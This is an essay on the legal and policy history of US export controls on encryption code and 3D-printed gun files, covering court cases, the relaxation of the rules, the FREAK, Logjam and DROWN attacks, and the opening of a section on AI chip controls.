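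Criminals used PGP too, and Stay mentions some who hid the records of their drug sales with it. A hostile government or a terrorist group could download it as easily as Amnesty could, and Zimmermann could not take it back from any of them. The most serious objection to what he and the cypherpunks did is that they made a decision about other people's safety that those people could not reverse.

The cypherpunks acknowledged that encryption could be dangerous. Timothy May, one of their founders, had written in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988) that many of the government's worries about criminals and national secrets were valid, but that they would not stop the technology from spreading. Others argued that privacy was worth the risk. Zimmermann compared steaming open letters one at a time to fishing with a hook and line, and automatically scanning email to fishing with a driftnet. In *Why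 I Wrote PGP* he added that if only suspicious people used envelopes, an envelope would attract suspicion, so innocent people should encrypt their ordinary email too.

May's argument is strongest for governments, which could hire mathematicians and build a system from published papers. It is weaker for a small gang or militant group, which might never have written its own software but could run a free program. Dissidents were in much the same position, so anything that made PGP easier for them to use made it easier for criminals too. But the export rules did little to keep PGP from American criminals, because it was legal to use inside the United States.

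PGP was hard to use, which limited both the harm and the good it did. James Donald, a cypherpunk who wrote his own encryption program, recalled in a 2008 comment on Financial Cryptography that the cypherpunks had produced many such tools "only to realize that no one wanted cryptographic tools". Users had to understand what the software was doing and think about it every time. He thought encryption succeeded when programmers built it into something people already wanted, such as Skype, so that users never had to notice it.

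## Court challenges to licensing the publication of code

While the cypherpunks were putting encryption online, Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each asked the US government whether they needed a licence to export code. The government said they did, and all three sued, arguing that the export rules violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech.

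The cases were hard because source code has two uses. A programmer can read it to learn how a method works, and a computer can run it once another program has translated it into machine instructions. If a court treats source code as text, requiring its author to get a licence before posting it is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. But if the court treats it as a device, the government can restrict it much as it restricts centrifuge parts, even though an engineer could learn from studying those too.

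### What the government has to prove

A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it doesn't, the government usually needs only a rational reason for its rule. If it does, the government has to justify the rule under one of two stricter standards.

Strict scrutiny applies mainly to laws that target speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law has some other target and burdens speech incidentally. The government must then show that the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A ban on using loudspeakers to criticise the mayor would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, while a ban on all loudspeakers after midnight would probably survive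 intermediate scrutiny.

Officials in a licensing system can also suppress speech by not answering applications. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and promptly go to court to justify a refusal. The arms export rules had no such safeguards.

### Karn's book and disk

In early 1994 Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, asked the State Department about the textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its jurisdiction, but it ruled that a floppy disk containing the same source code was a munition.

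Karn argued that the distinction between paper and disk made sense only if foreigners could not type. The government answered that a disk saves the work of typing and avoids the errors that come with it. That advantage was real but small, because a skilled typist could copy a short program in a day or so, and the PGP volunteers later rebuilt a far longer one from paper.

Karn sued in 1995 and lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey held that the arms export statute barred courts from reviewing the decision to put the disk on the Munitions List. On the constitutional claim, he assumed that the code was speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He ruled that the government met this standard because it was trying to keep foreigners from encrypting their messages and had no objection to the ideas in the code. He thought Congress and the president should decide whether encryption endangered the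 country.

The exemption for books helped the government meet one part of this test, because letting anyone export the ideas on paper suggested that officials were not trying to suppress them. On another part, the exemption made it harder to argue that controlling the disk achieved much, though Richey did not require the government to prove that it did.

An appeals court sent the case back to the lower court in January 1997 without deciding it, because the Commerce Department had taken over export controls on commercial encryption. Commerce also refused to exempt the disk from those controls. Karn filed an amended complaint, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any appeals court had ruled on his constitutional claim.

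### Bernstein's victory and its withdrawal

Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley. He wanted to publish the method, a paper explaining it and the source code. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and in August it told him that Snuffle was a munition. A year later he divided the material into five items and asked about each one, and the department classified all five, including the paper, as munitions.

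He sued in February 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The judge had to seal the exhibits containing the plaintiff's code because the rules he was challenging barred his lawyers from distributing it.

In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel became the first judge to hold that source code was speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That December she ruled that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked adequate procedural safeguards. By then the government was moving control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to amend his complaint to challenge the new rules as well. Patel struck down those rules in August 1997 and barred the government from enforcing them against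 Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program.

The government asked to have the order suspended during its appeal, arguing that posting two pages of Snuffle code on the web would damage national security. Patel narrowed her order to let Bernstein post only Snuffle and its updates. Two weeks later the appeals court suspended the narrower order too, so Bernstein still could not put his program online, although he had won three rulings in the district court.

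The rules affected his teaching too. He had become a professor at the University of Illinois at Chicago, where he planned to teach cryptography in the spring of 1997. The Commerce Department agreed not to act against him for teaching the course, for giving his students source code, or for running a course website that only computers on the university's network could reach. In March the two sides had to amend the agreement to add a dormitory network.

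In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a later appeals court ruling on files for printed guns, reviews the panel's reasoning. The majority found that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely, test them and review one another's work. It therefore treated encryption source code, as cryptographers used it, as expression. It gave no opinion on object code, the machine-language version that a computer runs, because nobody had offered evidence that people used it to express anything.

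The majority then held that the licensing rules put too few limits on officials' discretion. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought national security required it, had no firm deadline for completing the process, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. In dissent, Judge Nelson saw encryption source code as a building tool, which academics might share to show what they had built but whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

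At the government's request, a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges agreed in September 1999 to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. Before the rehearing could take place, the January 2000 rules removed much of what Bernstein had objected to, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued in a new complaint that the relaxed rules were still too burdensome. In 2003 Patel ruled that he lacked standing to challenge them, which ended the case in the government's favor.

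The 1999 appeals court opinion in *Bernstein* binds no court, even in the western states, because the court withdrew it. Patel's earlier rulings do not bind other judges either, because a district court decides only the case in front of it. Lawyers can still quote the reasoning in both, and a judge who finds it persuasive can adopt it. Krause, for example, calls the withdrawn opinion "illuminating". People often cite *Bernstein* as the precedent that made code protected speech, and EFF's summary of the case ends with the 1999 victory without mentioning the withdrawal.

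### Junger's win in the Sixth Circuit

Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wrote encryption programs to show his students how computers work and wanted to post them on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but needed a licence to export the programs electronically. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people exported encryption source code mostly for what it could do and rarely to communicate ideas.

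The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that ruling in April 2000. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. As Krause points out, this reasoning went further than the Ninth Circuit panel's. The panel relied on evidence of how cryptographers used source code, while the Sixth Circuit found it enough that programmers could use it to exchange ideas.

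Junger won only part of what he wanted. The court held that code's function mattered at the next stage, when judges decide how far the government may regulate it, and it chose intermediate scrutiny. It then sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

To meet that standard, the government would have had to show that the harm was real and that its rules would materially reduce it. Officials had been free to ignore foreign availability, but Junger could have made the obvious argument that it left the controls keeping little from anyone, and so doing little for national security. But the government had already relaxed its rules in January, and no later ruling in the case decided whether the old ones had been constitutional.

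Of the three suits, only Junger's left an appeals court precedent that source code is speech, and that precedent binds only the federal courts in those four states. No appeals court decision still in force has struck down an export control on code.

### Corley and code that unlocks films

A copyright case soon showed how a government could win even after a court accepted that code was speech. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from films on DVD. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans distributing tools for getting round copy protection.

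In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, treated code differently depending on whom the programmer was communicating with. It held that instructions to a computer are never protected speech. A program's communication with an ordinary user may be protected, depending on what it conveys and whether it engages the user's mind. Communication between programmers is speech, and the court included object code because some programmers can understand it.

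DeCSS therefore counted as speech, but Corley lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because it targeted the program's ability to make a computer unlock a DVD. The court held that this ability was not speech, even though a programmer might also learn something from reading the code.

Export officials could make the same argument about encryption software, but the copyright law bans certain tools and leaves a court to decide whether someone has distributed one. The export rules instead required an author to get an official's permission before publishing, which the Ninth Circuit panel had objected to most.

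### Files for a plastic pistol

The question came up again in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by a law student named Cody Wilson, posted files for making a gun to its website for anyone to download. The company had designed the gun, a single-shot pistol called the Liberator, to be made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic.

Within days the State Department told the company to remove ten sets of files, because posting them where foreigners could download them might be an unlicensed export under ITAR. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the Liberator about 100,000 times, and others kept copies available on file-sharing sites. The department also told the company to apply for a ruling on whether ITAR covered the files. The department took about two years to rule, and classified the Liberator files, among others, as controlled.

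Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued in May 2015. They asked for a preliminary injunction that would have let the company post its files while the case continued. The district court refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

The majority compared the harm each side would suffer if the court made a mistake at this early stage, without deciding whether the files were speech. A mistaken block would take away the company's right to publish for a time, while mistakenly allowing publication would give foreigners the files for good. Judge Warren had reasoned the same way when he blocked the hydrogen-bomb article in 1979.

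This reasoning is strongest for files the company had not yet released and much weaker for the Liberator, which people abroad could already download from other sites. It also favours the government in almost any dispute about publishing digital files, because nobody can recall a file once it spreads. Judge Edith Jones argued in dissent that the majority should have asked whether the company was likely to win, and she thought it was. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018.

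### The settlement and the states' suits

The Trump administration settled that summer. The State Department agreed to let the company publish its files and to pay about $40,000 towards its legal costs. The files went back online on 27 July 2018. Eight states and the District of Columbia then sued the department, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle temporarily blocked the part of the settlement that allowed publication.

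Lasnik's rulings concerned how the department had changed its rules more than whether the company had a right to publish. In August 2018 he found that the department had probably broken the law by lifting the control without giving Congress the required notice. In November 2019 he held that it had also failed to explain why it reversed its position after telling the courts for years that the files endangered national security.

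He also noted that the company could still distribute its files inside the United States by post, email or secure transfer. From August to November 2018 it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. The export rules therefore had little effect on Americans who were willing to order the files. They mainly kept the company from offering a free download to everyone in the world.

### The 2020 rule on gun files

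In March 2020, the government moved most non-military firearms to the Commerce Department's list. The EAR's exclusion for published information would have exempted the gun files from export controls, so the Commerce Department added an exception, section 734.7(c).

Under the exception, software or technology posted on the internet stays under the EAR if it is in an electronic format ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool that can use it to make a complete firearm or its frame or receiver. The frame or receiver is the central part that American law treats as the gun itself. An exporter needs a licence to post such a file where people abroad can download it.

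The exception is narrow. It does not cover printed books or a file for an ammunition magazine or another lesser part, and it may not cover a drawing or design file that someone must convert before a machine can use it. This makes the rule easier to defend in court, because the government can argue that it restricts what a file does without restricting what people can learn from it. It also makes the rule easier to evade, since converting a design into printer instructions is routine for anyone who owns a 3D printer.

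More than 20 states sued again because they thought the Commerce Department's rule was too weak. Lasnik kept the files under the State Department's control while the case continued. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit overturned his order, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions to take items off the Munitions List. Karn had lost partly because courts could not review a decision to put an item on the list. The Ninth Circuit did not consider whether the gun-file rule was constitutional, and no appeals court has decided that since.

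### New Jersey's law and the five-part test

New Jersey acted on its own rather than depend on federal controls. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it published the files for people in the state. That November the legislature made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun, magazine or other gun part to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed manufacturer. The law is domestic, but it raises the same question about code as the export rules, and Defense Distributed challenged it on the same grounds.

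The courts spent years arguing over where to hear the case. A Texas judge transferred it to New Jersey in 2021. In 2022, the Fifth Circuit ruled that the transfer was improper and told the Texas court to ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court repeatedly refused to return it.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled for the state. Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but held that courts cannot assume it does. The person claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. A court should consider:

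- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- what purpose it serves;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause rejects the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code with a musical score. She argues that music is always expressive, and that writing a score does not make it able to perform a task. She also argues that code does not earn free-speech protection just because it could teach somebody something. Robbing a bank would teach an onlooker how to rob one, but no one has a free-speech right to do it. She thinks code is more like navigation charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as technical tools because people simply rely on them.

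Defense Distributed failed this test because it gave too little detail about its files in its complaint. It listed file types and stated that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but it did not explain what each file contained or how people used it. Krause could not tell from the complaint whether the files "concerning" the Liberator were instructions for making the weapon or a history of it. The company had declined the district court's offer to let it add the missing facts.

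The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* goes further than the ruling, arguing that the court's logic "fully applies" to working code for printed guns. Everytown is a gun control group that supported New Jersey in the case. Krause acknowledges that design files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code, and she leaves the question open. Model weights raise the same difficulty.

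The company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that the Third Circuit considered what code does at the wrong stage. In their view, the First Amendment covers code that communicates information, and a judge should consider what the code does only when deciding whether the government's restriction is justified. They note that in 2022 another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, said that every circuit to consider the issue had agreed that code is speech.

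The order of these steps determines who has to produce evidence. Suppose someone posts a file of printer instructions without comment. On the petitioners' view, New Jersey would have to show that its law advances an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Under the Third Circuit's test, the person who posted the file must first show that people use it to communicate. If that person cannot, the state needs only a rational reason for its law.

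For a well-prepared plaintiff, the difference may be small. Bernstein's lawyers gave the court statements from many programmers and scientists, along with a short COBOL program that a person could easily read. With that evidence, he would probably have passed the Third Circuit's test. Even if the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment covers Defense Distributed's code, a court could then find the law justified and rule against the group, as happened to Corley.

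Two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision, a federal district court in Florida called the reasoning persuasive and applied the same test. Under that test, it denied temporary protection to CTRLPew, another plaintiff with a First Amendment claim about code.

The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. In September the court asked for a response, which the state filed on 25 November. By early December the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case. Even if they take it, they may not address code, because the petition also asks them to resolve a dispute over where the case belongs.

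### What the controls changed in practice

The encryption rules most clearly affected the people who obeyed them. Bernstein could not freely publish his own work for more than seven years, and a professor needed the government's agreement to run a course website. Meanwhile, the code on Karn's disk, and much more, was available from sites outside the United States, so keeping Bernstein from publishing did little to stop a foreign government that wanted encryption.

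The gun-file controls have changed how Defense Distributed distributes its files. Since 2020 it has screened visitors before sending them the files over encrypted connections. It turns away unlicensed people in New Jersey and, probably because of the federal gun-file rule, people outside the United States. A person in London or Tokyo, where gun laws are strict, can no longer get the files from their original publisher with one click.

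That person can probably still find the files elsewhere. Blackman and Flores write that "millions of downloads" followed the company's postings in 2012–13 and 2018. The figure comes from the company's side and covers many kinds of file, but even a small fraction of those downloads would be enough to keep copies circulating. Unlike centrifuge parts, a 3D printer is a cheap consumer product that anyone can buy without a licence.

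New designs also don't depend on American publishers. In 2020 a designer in Germany who called himself JStark released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can build without buying any regulated gun parts. Rebels in Myanmar have since made and used it. Having to search for a trustworthy copy may have deterred some people who would have printed a gun using files from an official website, but nobody has measured how many.

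## Why the United States relaxed encryption controls, and what they had achieved

The lawsuits over encryption code had much less left to challenge after January 2000, when the government relaxed the rules they contested. This was the largest of several steps to loosen the controls. In early 1996 an American company could readily export general-purpose encryption only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. By the end of 2000 the company could sell keys of any length to nearly every private buyer in the world.

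The table draws on the Congressional Research Service and on a history by Diffie and Landau (2000), *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with a commercial interest in looser rules. "Key recovery" means someone other than the user keeps a way to decrypt messages, so that officials can obtain it.

| Date | What companies could newly export, usually after a government review |
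|---|---|
| 1992 | Products with approved ciphers and keys of up to 40 bits |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products, if the maker agreed to develop key recovery within two years; any key length with key recovery |
| May 1997 | Any key length, in products designed for financial transactions |
| Late 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise; stronger ones for insurers, medical users, online merchants and American companies' subsidiaries |
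| January 2000 | Any key length to private buyers; widely sold "retail" products to governments too |
| October 2000 | Easier terms for 23 countries, including the European Union's members, with no separate rules for government buyers |

Countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism stayed excluded throughout.

### Clipper and key escrow

The government had hoped to allow stronger encryption while keeping the ability to read encrypted communications. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip had a permanent key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy, an arrangement known as key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted so that the permanent key could unlock it. An investigator with legal authority could collect both halves of the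 permanent key, recover the call's key and listen.

The government adopted Clipper as a standard in February 1994, but few people bought it. Foreign companies had little reason to choose a telephone whose keys the American government held. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also showed that year that a user could keep investigators from decrypting a call by making a fake block that the other chip would accept.

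The government then used export licences to promote the same idea under the name of key recovery. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), the executive order that moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, allowed controls to include measures to promote "a key recovery management infrastructure". Companies that agreed to build this infrastructure could export 56-bit products for two years. The government dropped this condition in September 1998, before the two years were up.

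By then the policy was hurting the companies it was meant to persuade. That month, a committee advising the president reported that foreign governments and security firms were telling customers every American encryption product had a back door.

Diffie and Landau think the campaign for key escrow also weakened support for controls inside the government. Officials defended key escrow in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their proposals came to suit the police, who want one suspect's messages and can get a court order. Intelligence agencies want to search foreign traffic secretly and in bulk, and they argued less forcefully for the proposals as these met fewer of their needs.

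When escrow failed, the government lost its long-term plan, which was to trade export permission for access to keys. It could still have kept the limit at 56 bits, but it came under pressure, mostly from business, to relax the controls further.

### Online commerce and foreign rivals

Diffie and Landau name the internet as the most visible cause of the relaxation. Banks and shops could not safely take payments online without encryption. The typical American computer company also made more than half its sales abroad. Encryption was usually a small part of a product, but a customer who needed it might reject the whole product if the encryption was weak.

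The order in which the government relaxed the rules supports this explanation. Banks got the early exceptions, followed by insurers, hospitals and online merchants. The White House (1996) had already cited the spread of encryption in ordinary business, and the market's importance to the American economy, when it moved control of commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department.

That summer, the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an outside review commissioned by Congress, had strengthened the industry's case. The review panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended that companies be able to export 56-bit products easily, and that officials loosen the controls gradually and keep some of them. Many of the panel's sixteen members were former officials, and opponents of the controls had expected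 it to side with the government. Thirteen members had security clearances, so officials could not easily reply that secret evidence would have changed the panel's conclusions.

Companies also argued that the controls were giving business to foreign competitors. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard, and the team judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

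Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the survey. The count also doesn't measure how many copies each product sold. In 1996, a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were weaker than labeled. According to the study, customers could not detect this weakness and sometimes bought the foreign products.

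In *International Cryptography*, Schneier (1999) complained that officials first denied that foreign encryption products existed and then, after studies found hundreds, dismissed them as no good. Both positions became harder to defend as foreign companies won large customers.

The clearest case of American companies losing business is the growth of the German company Brokat. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in the export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software, according to the president's advisory committee. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had helped it enter a much larger business, although a good product and a growing market must have helped too.

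### Congress and the allies

From 1996 members of Congress introduced bills to give officials much less say over encryption exports. One sponsor told a U.S. Senate hearing that his bill, PROTECT, would allow an American product to be exported as soon as a foreign one matched its strength. In 1999 a House bill called SAFE passed all five committees that had to consider it and was heading for a vote by the full House. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself.

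The timing suggests that the bill forced the decision, but Congress probably could not have imposed the change alone. The House armed services and intelligence committees had approved much more restrictive versions, and supporters never had nearly enough votes to override a veto. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Changing the regulations pleased the industry and left officials free to tighten them again, which a statute would have prevented.

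The military had its own reason to want looser rules. It was trying to save money by buying commercial software, and companies would not build strong encryption into that software if they could not sell it abroad.

Allied governments had already been moving in the same direction. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Union both argued for looser controls in 1997. The United States seemed to reverse the trend in December 1998, when it persuaded the Wassenaar countries to review mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Then a report for the European Parliament drew attention to Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that they needed encryption to protect themselves from American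 spying.

In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end its controls on encryption exports among its members and to close trading partners. The United States announced similar terms in July and issued the rules in October. The European decision fairly clearly prompted this change, because American companies would otherwise have faced a new disadvantage within months of the January rules. European policy is a weaker explanation for the January rules, which came before the European announcement.

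### Lawsuits and disobedience

The lawsuits influenced how the government wrote its rules. Seven months after the first ruling for Bernstein, President Clinton stated in a November 1996 order that encryption software needed controls because of its "functional capacity", whatever its value as information. After companies and privacy groups protested, the Commerce Department broadened its proposed exception for source code between September 1999 and January 2000, allowing people to post free source code online if they notified the government.

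That concession let the government ask the courts to end Bernstein's case before a higher court could strike down the controls. Litigation is therefore probably a major reason published code got good terms. It is a weaker explanation for why companies could sell finished products with 128-bit keys, since none of the three suits was about such sales.

Disobedience had the least visible effect on the rules. PGP had reached other countries by 1991, yet the 40-bit limit lasted another five years. Activists could distribute a free program abroad, but not provide banks with a supported product from a company that obeyed the law. Their best claim to influence is that they made the controls look futile and helped turn a technical regulation into a public cause. Diffie and Landau give more weight to the wider growth of open-source software, whose programmers were scattered around the world and often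 ignored the rules without doing so as a protest.

Online commerce would probably have ended the limits on key length even without the protests and lawsuits, though perhaps a year or two later.

### How weak a 40-bit key was

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who tries them one by one will find the right key halfway through on average:

average search time = 2^(k − 1) / (keys tried per second)

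where k is the key's length in bits. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, recovered the 40-bit key to a test session that Hal Finney had recorded with Netscape's browser. It took him eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and two parallel computers. That is more than two years of work for a single workstation, so Diffie and Landau may exaggerate when they write that a personal computer of 1992 could have broken such a message in about a month. Even so, anyone with access to a university's computers could do it.

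Finding a 56-bit key by trying every possibility takes about 65,000 times as long as finding a 40-bit key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation used a machine that cost under $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in less than three days. Two months later the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products freely, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

Weak keys reached users through ordinary products. Netscape designed SSL, which encrypts a browser's connection to a website, while the 40-bit limit was in force. In one export mode, the browser created a 128-bit key, sent 88 bits of it unencrypted and encrypted only the other 40. The export modes also limited RSA keys to 512 bits. American websites had to serve both strong domestic browsers and weak foreign ones, so each browser sent a list of the modes it supported and the website picked one.

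The limits affected Americans too. Selling two versions of a product cost more than selling one, and the stronger version made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold the weaker version everywhere or left encryption out. Foreign buyers could sometimes add stronger encryption themselves. Baltimore Technologies, an Anglo-Irish company, sold a program that sent traffic from 40-bit browsers through its own 128-bit encryption.

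### What intelligence agencies gained

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. They think it worked by keeping encryption out of ordinary products, which mattered more to an intelligence agency than keeping good ciphers from determined foreigners.

Their argument depends on how agencies intercept messages in bulk. The equipment has only a fraction of a second to select each message for recording or discard it. It can search plain text for a name or a telephone number, but it has to decrypt an encrypted message first. A machine 10,000 times as fast as Doligez's computers would still need more than a minute per key, so it could read only about 1,250 messages a day. Even 40-bit encryption would therefore have been a serious obstacle if a few per cent of the world's traffic had used it. The agencies gained most when a product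 had no encryption at all, and the Commerce Department and NSA's own study found that export controls may have discouraged companies from adding it.

The controls probably gave US agencies several more years of easy access to ordinary business and private communications. They were much less effective against foreign governments that employed their own cryptographers or bought Swiss or German equipment. No public record shows how much useful intelligence resulted. Criminals and other governments could also read the same unprotected messages.

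The controls also weren't the only reason people went without encryption. Diffie and Landau mention that it is difficult to add to communication systems and of little use until nearly everyone has it. The web stayed mostly unencrypted long after 2000, and encrypted pages didn't make up half of those loaded by Firefox users until early 2017. If removing the controls had so little immediate effect, they can't have been the main obstacle by then. They may have mattered more in the early 1990s, when programmers were designing the web and could have encrypted everything from the start.

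### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

The export modes stayed in web software after the rules that required them ended. Browser makers eventually stopped offering them, but many websites still accepted them. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found three ways to use them to attack modern browsers.

FREAK, which researchers announced in March 2015, works against RSA connections. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) lays out the steps:

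1. A browser asks a website for an ordinary, strong RSA connection.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network between them changes the request to ask for export-grade RSA.
3. The website replies with a 512-bit RSA key and signs it.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the key into its two primes and so works out the private key.
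6. The browser uses the weak key to encrypt the secret that protects the connection. The attacker decrypts it and can then read or change everything.

Factoring one key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. That is too slow to do while a page loads, but many websites kept the same export key until the server restarted, so an attacker could factor the key once and use it for days. The researchers demonstrated this on the NSA's public website.

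Censys' *The FREAK Attack* reports that 26.3 per cent of all servers offering encrypted web pages accepted export-grade RSA on 3 March 2015. The share was 36.7 per cent among servers with certificates that browsers trusted. Most of the trusted servers that accepted it belonged to a few large companies that deliver pages for other websites, and the share fell to 6.5 per cent once those companies changed their settings. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the FREAK bug affected Apple's Safari, Internet Explorer and most mobile browsers.

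Logjam, also from 2015, attacks a different method of agreeing on a key that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. The two sides share a prime p and a number g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, and the website picks b and sends g^b mod p. Each can then calculate g^(ab) mod p, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper who works out b can calculate it too, and export rules had made b easier to work out by limiting p to 512 bits.

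The attacker again changes the browser's request to ask for the export mode. The website signs its values of p, g and g^b, but not its choice of mode, so the attacker can pass the values on as if they belonged to an ordinary connection, and the browser accepts the short prime. The fault is in the protocol's design, so the attack doesn't need a programming bug.

The attacker still has to find b, but most of that work depends only on p. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found that 82 per cent of the vulnerable websites used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. In March 2015 the attack worked on 8.4 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular web domains.

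DROWN could break a connection even when the browser and website both used strong encryption. It exploits SSLv2, a version of SSL from the 1990s. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections, each of which begins with a secret that the browser encrypts with the website's RSA key. The attacker then alters copies of these encrypted secrets and sends them to any server that has the same RSA key and still accepts SSLv2.

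The old server decrypts each copy. If the result has the right format, the server treats five bytes of it as a 40-bit export key and sends back a message encrypted with that key. The attacker tries all 2^40 keys to find the five bytes, which reveal a little about the original secret. After about 40,000 connections, the attacker can recover the secret for one recorded session and decrypt that session.

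Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, did this in under eight hours for $440. By then a $400 graphics card could try every 40-bit key in about 36 minutes. They found that 33 per cent of servers offering encrypted web pages were vulnerable, as were 22 per cent of those with trusted certificates. Only 17 per cent of servers accepted SSLv2 themselves. The other vulnerable servers shared an RSA key with a machine that did, often an email server.

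These percentages count servers that an attacker could have exploited, and the number actually exploited is unknown. The export rules were also only partly to blame, because people left obsolete modes switched on for fifteen years. FREAK needed a bug in the browser, and SSLv2 had other serious flaws. A faster version of DROWN used bugs in a common software library, needed no large computation and worked on 26 per cent of servers. Still, the three main attacks depended on the 512-bit and 40-bit modes, which the designers had added to satisfy the export rules.

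### The encryption rules that remain

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the policy that replaced the limits on key length. The government would review products before sale, collect reports after export, and keep the power to block exports of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. That is still the basic arrangement in 2026.

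The Commerce Control List still covers many products with keys longer than 56 bits, but most can be exported without an individual licence. Companies can classify many products themselves and report them once a year. Others, such as some network equipment and encryption components, need a government review that normally takes 30 days. Certain powerful products still need a licence for sale to governments outside a list of mostly allied countries. Sales to embargoed countries remain restricted, and encryption designed for military use stays on the Munitions List.

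People who publish encryption source code online usually need no permission. Until March 2021 they had to email the web address to BIS and the NSA. Now they must do so only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, such as a secret cipher that no recognised standards body has approved or published.

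## How well controls on AI chips have worked since 2022

AI chips are far easier to control than encryption software was, partly because few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. Three companies produce nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the processor. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. All these firms rely on American technology, so American rules cover most of the world's supply.

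The number of chips smuggled also matters. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands, so getting a hundred into China hardly helps. Data centres of that size also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But a server with eight chips can cost more than $300,000 and still fit on a pallet, and it may pass through several resellers before anyone switches it on.

### How the rules measure a chip

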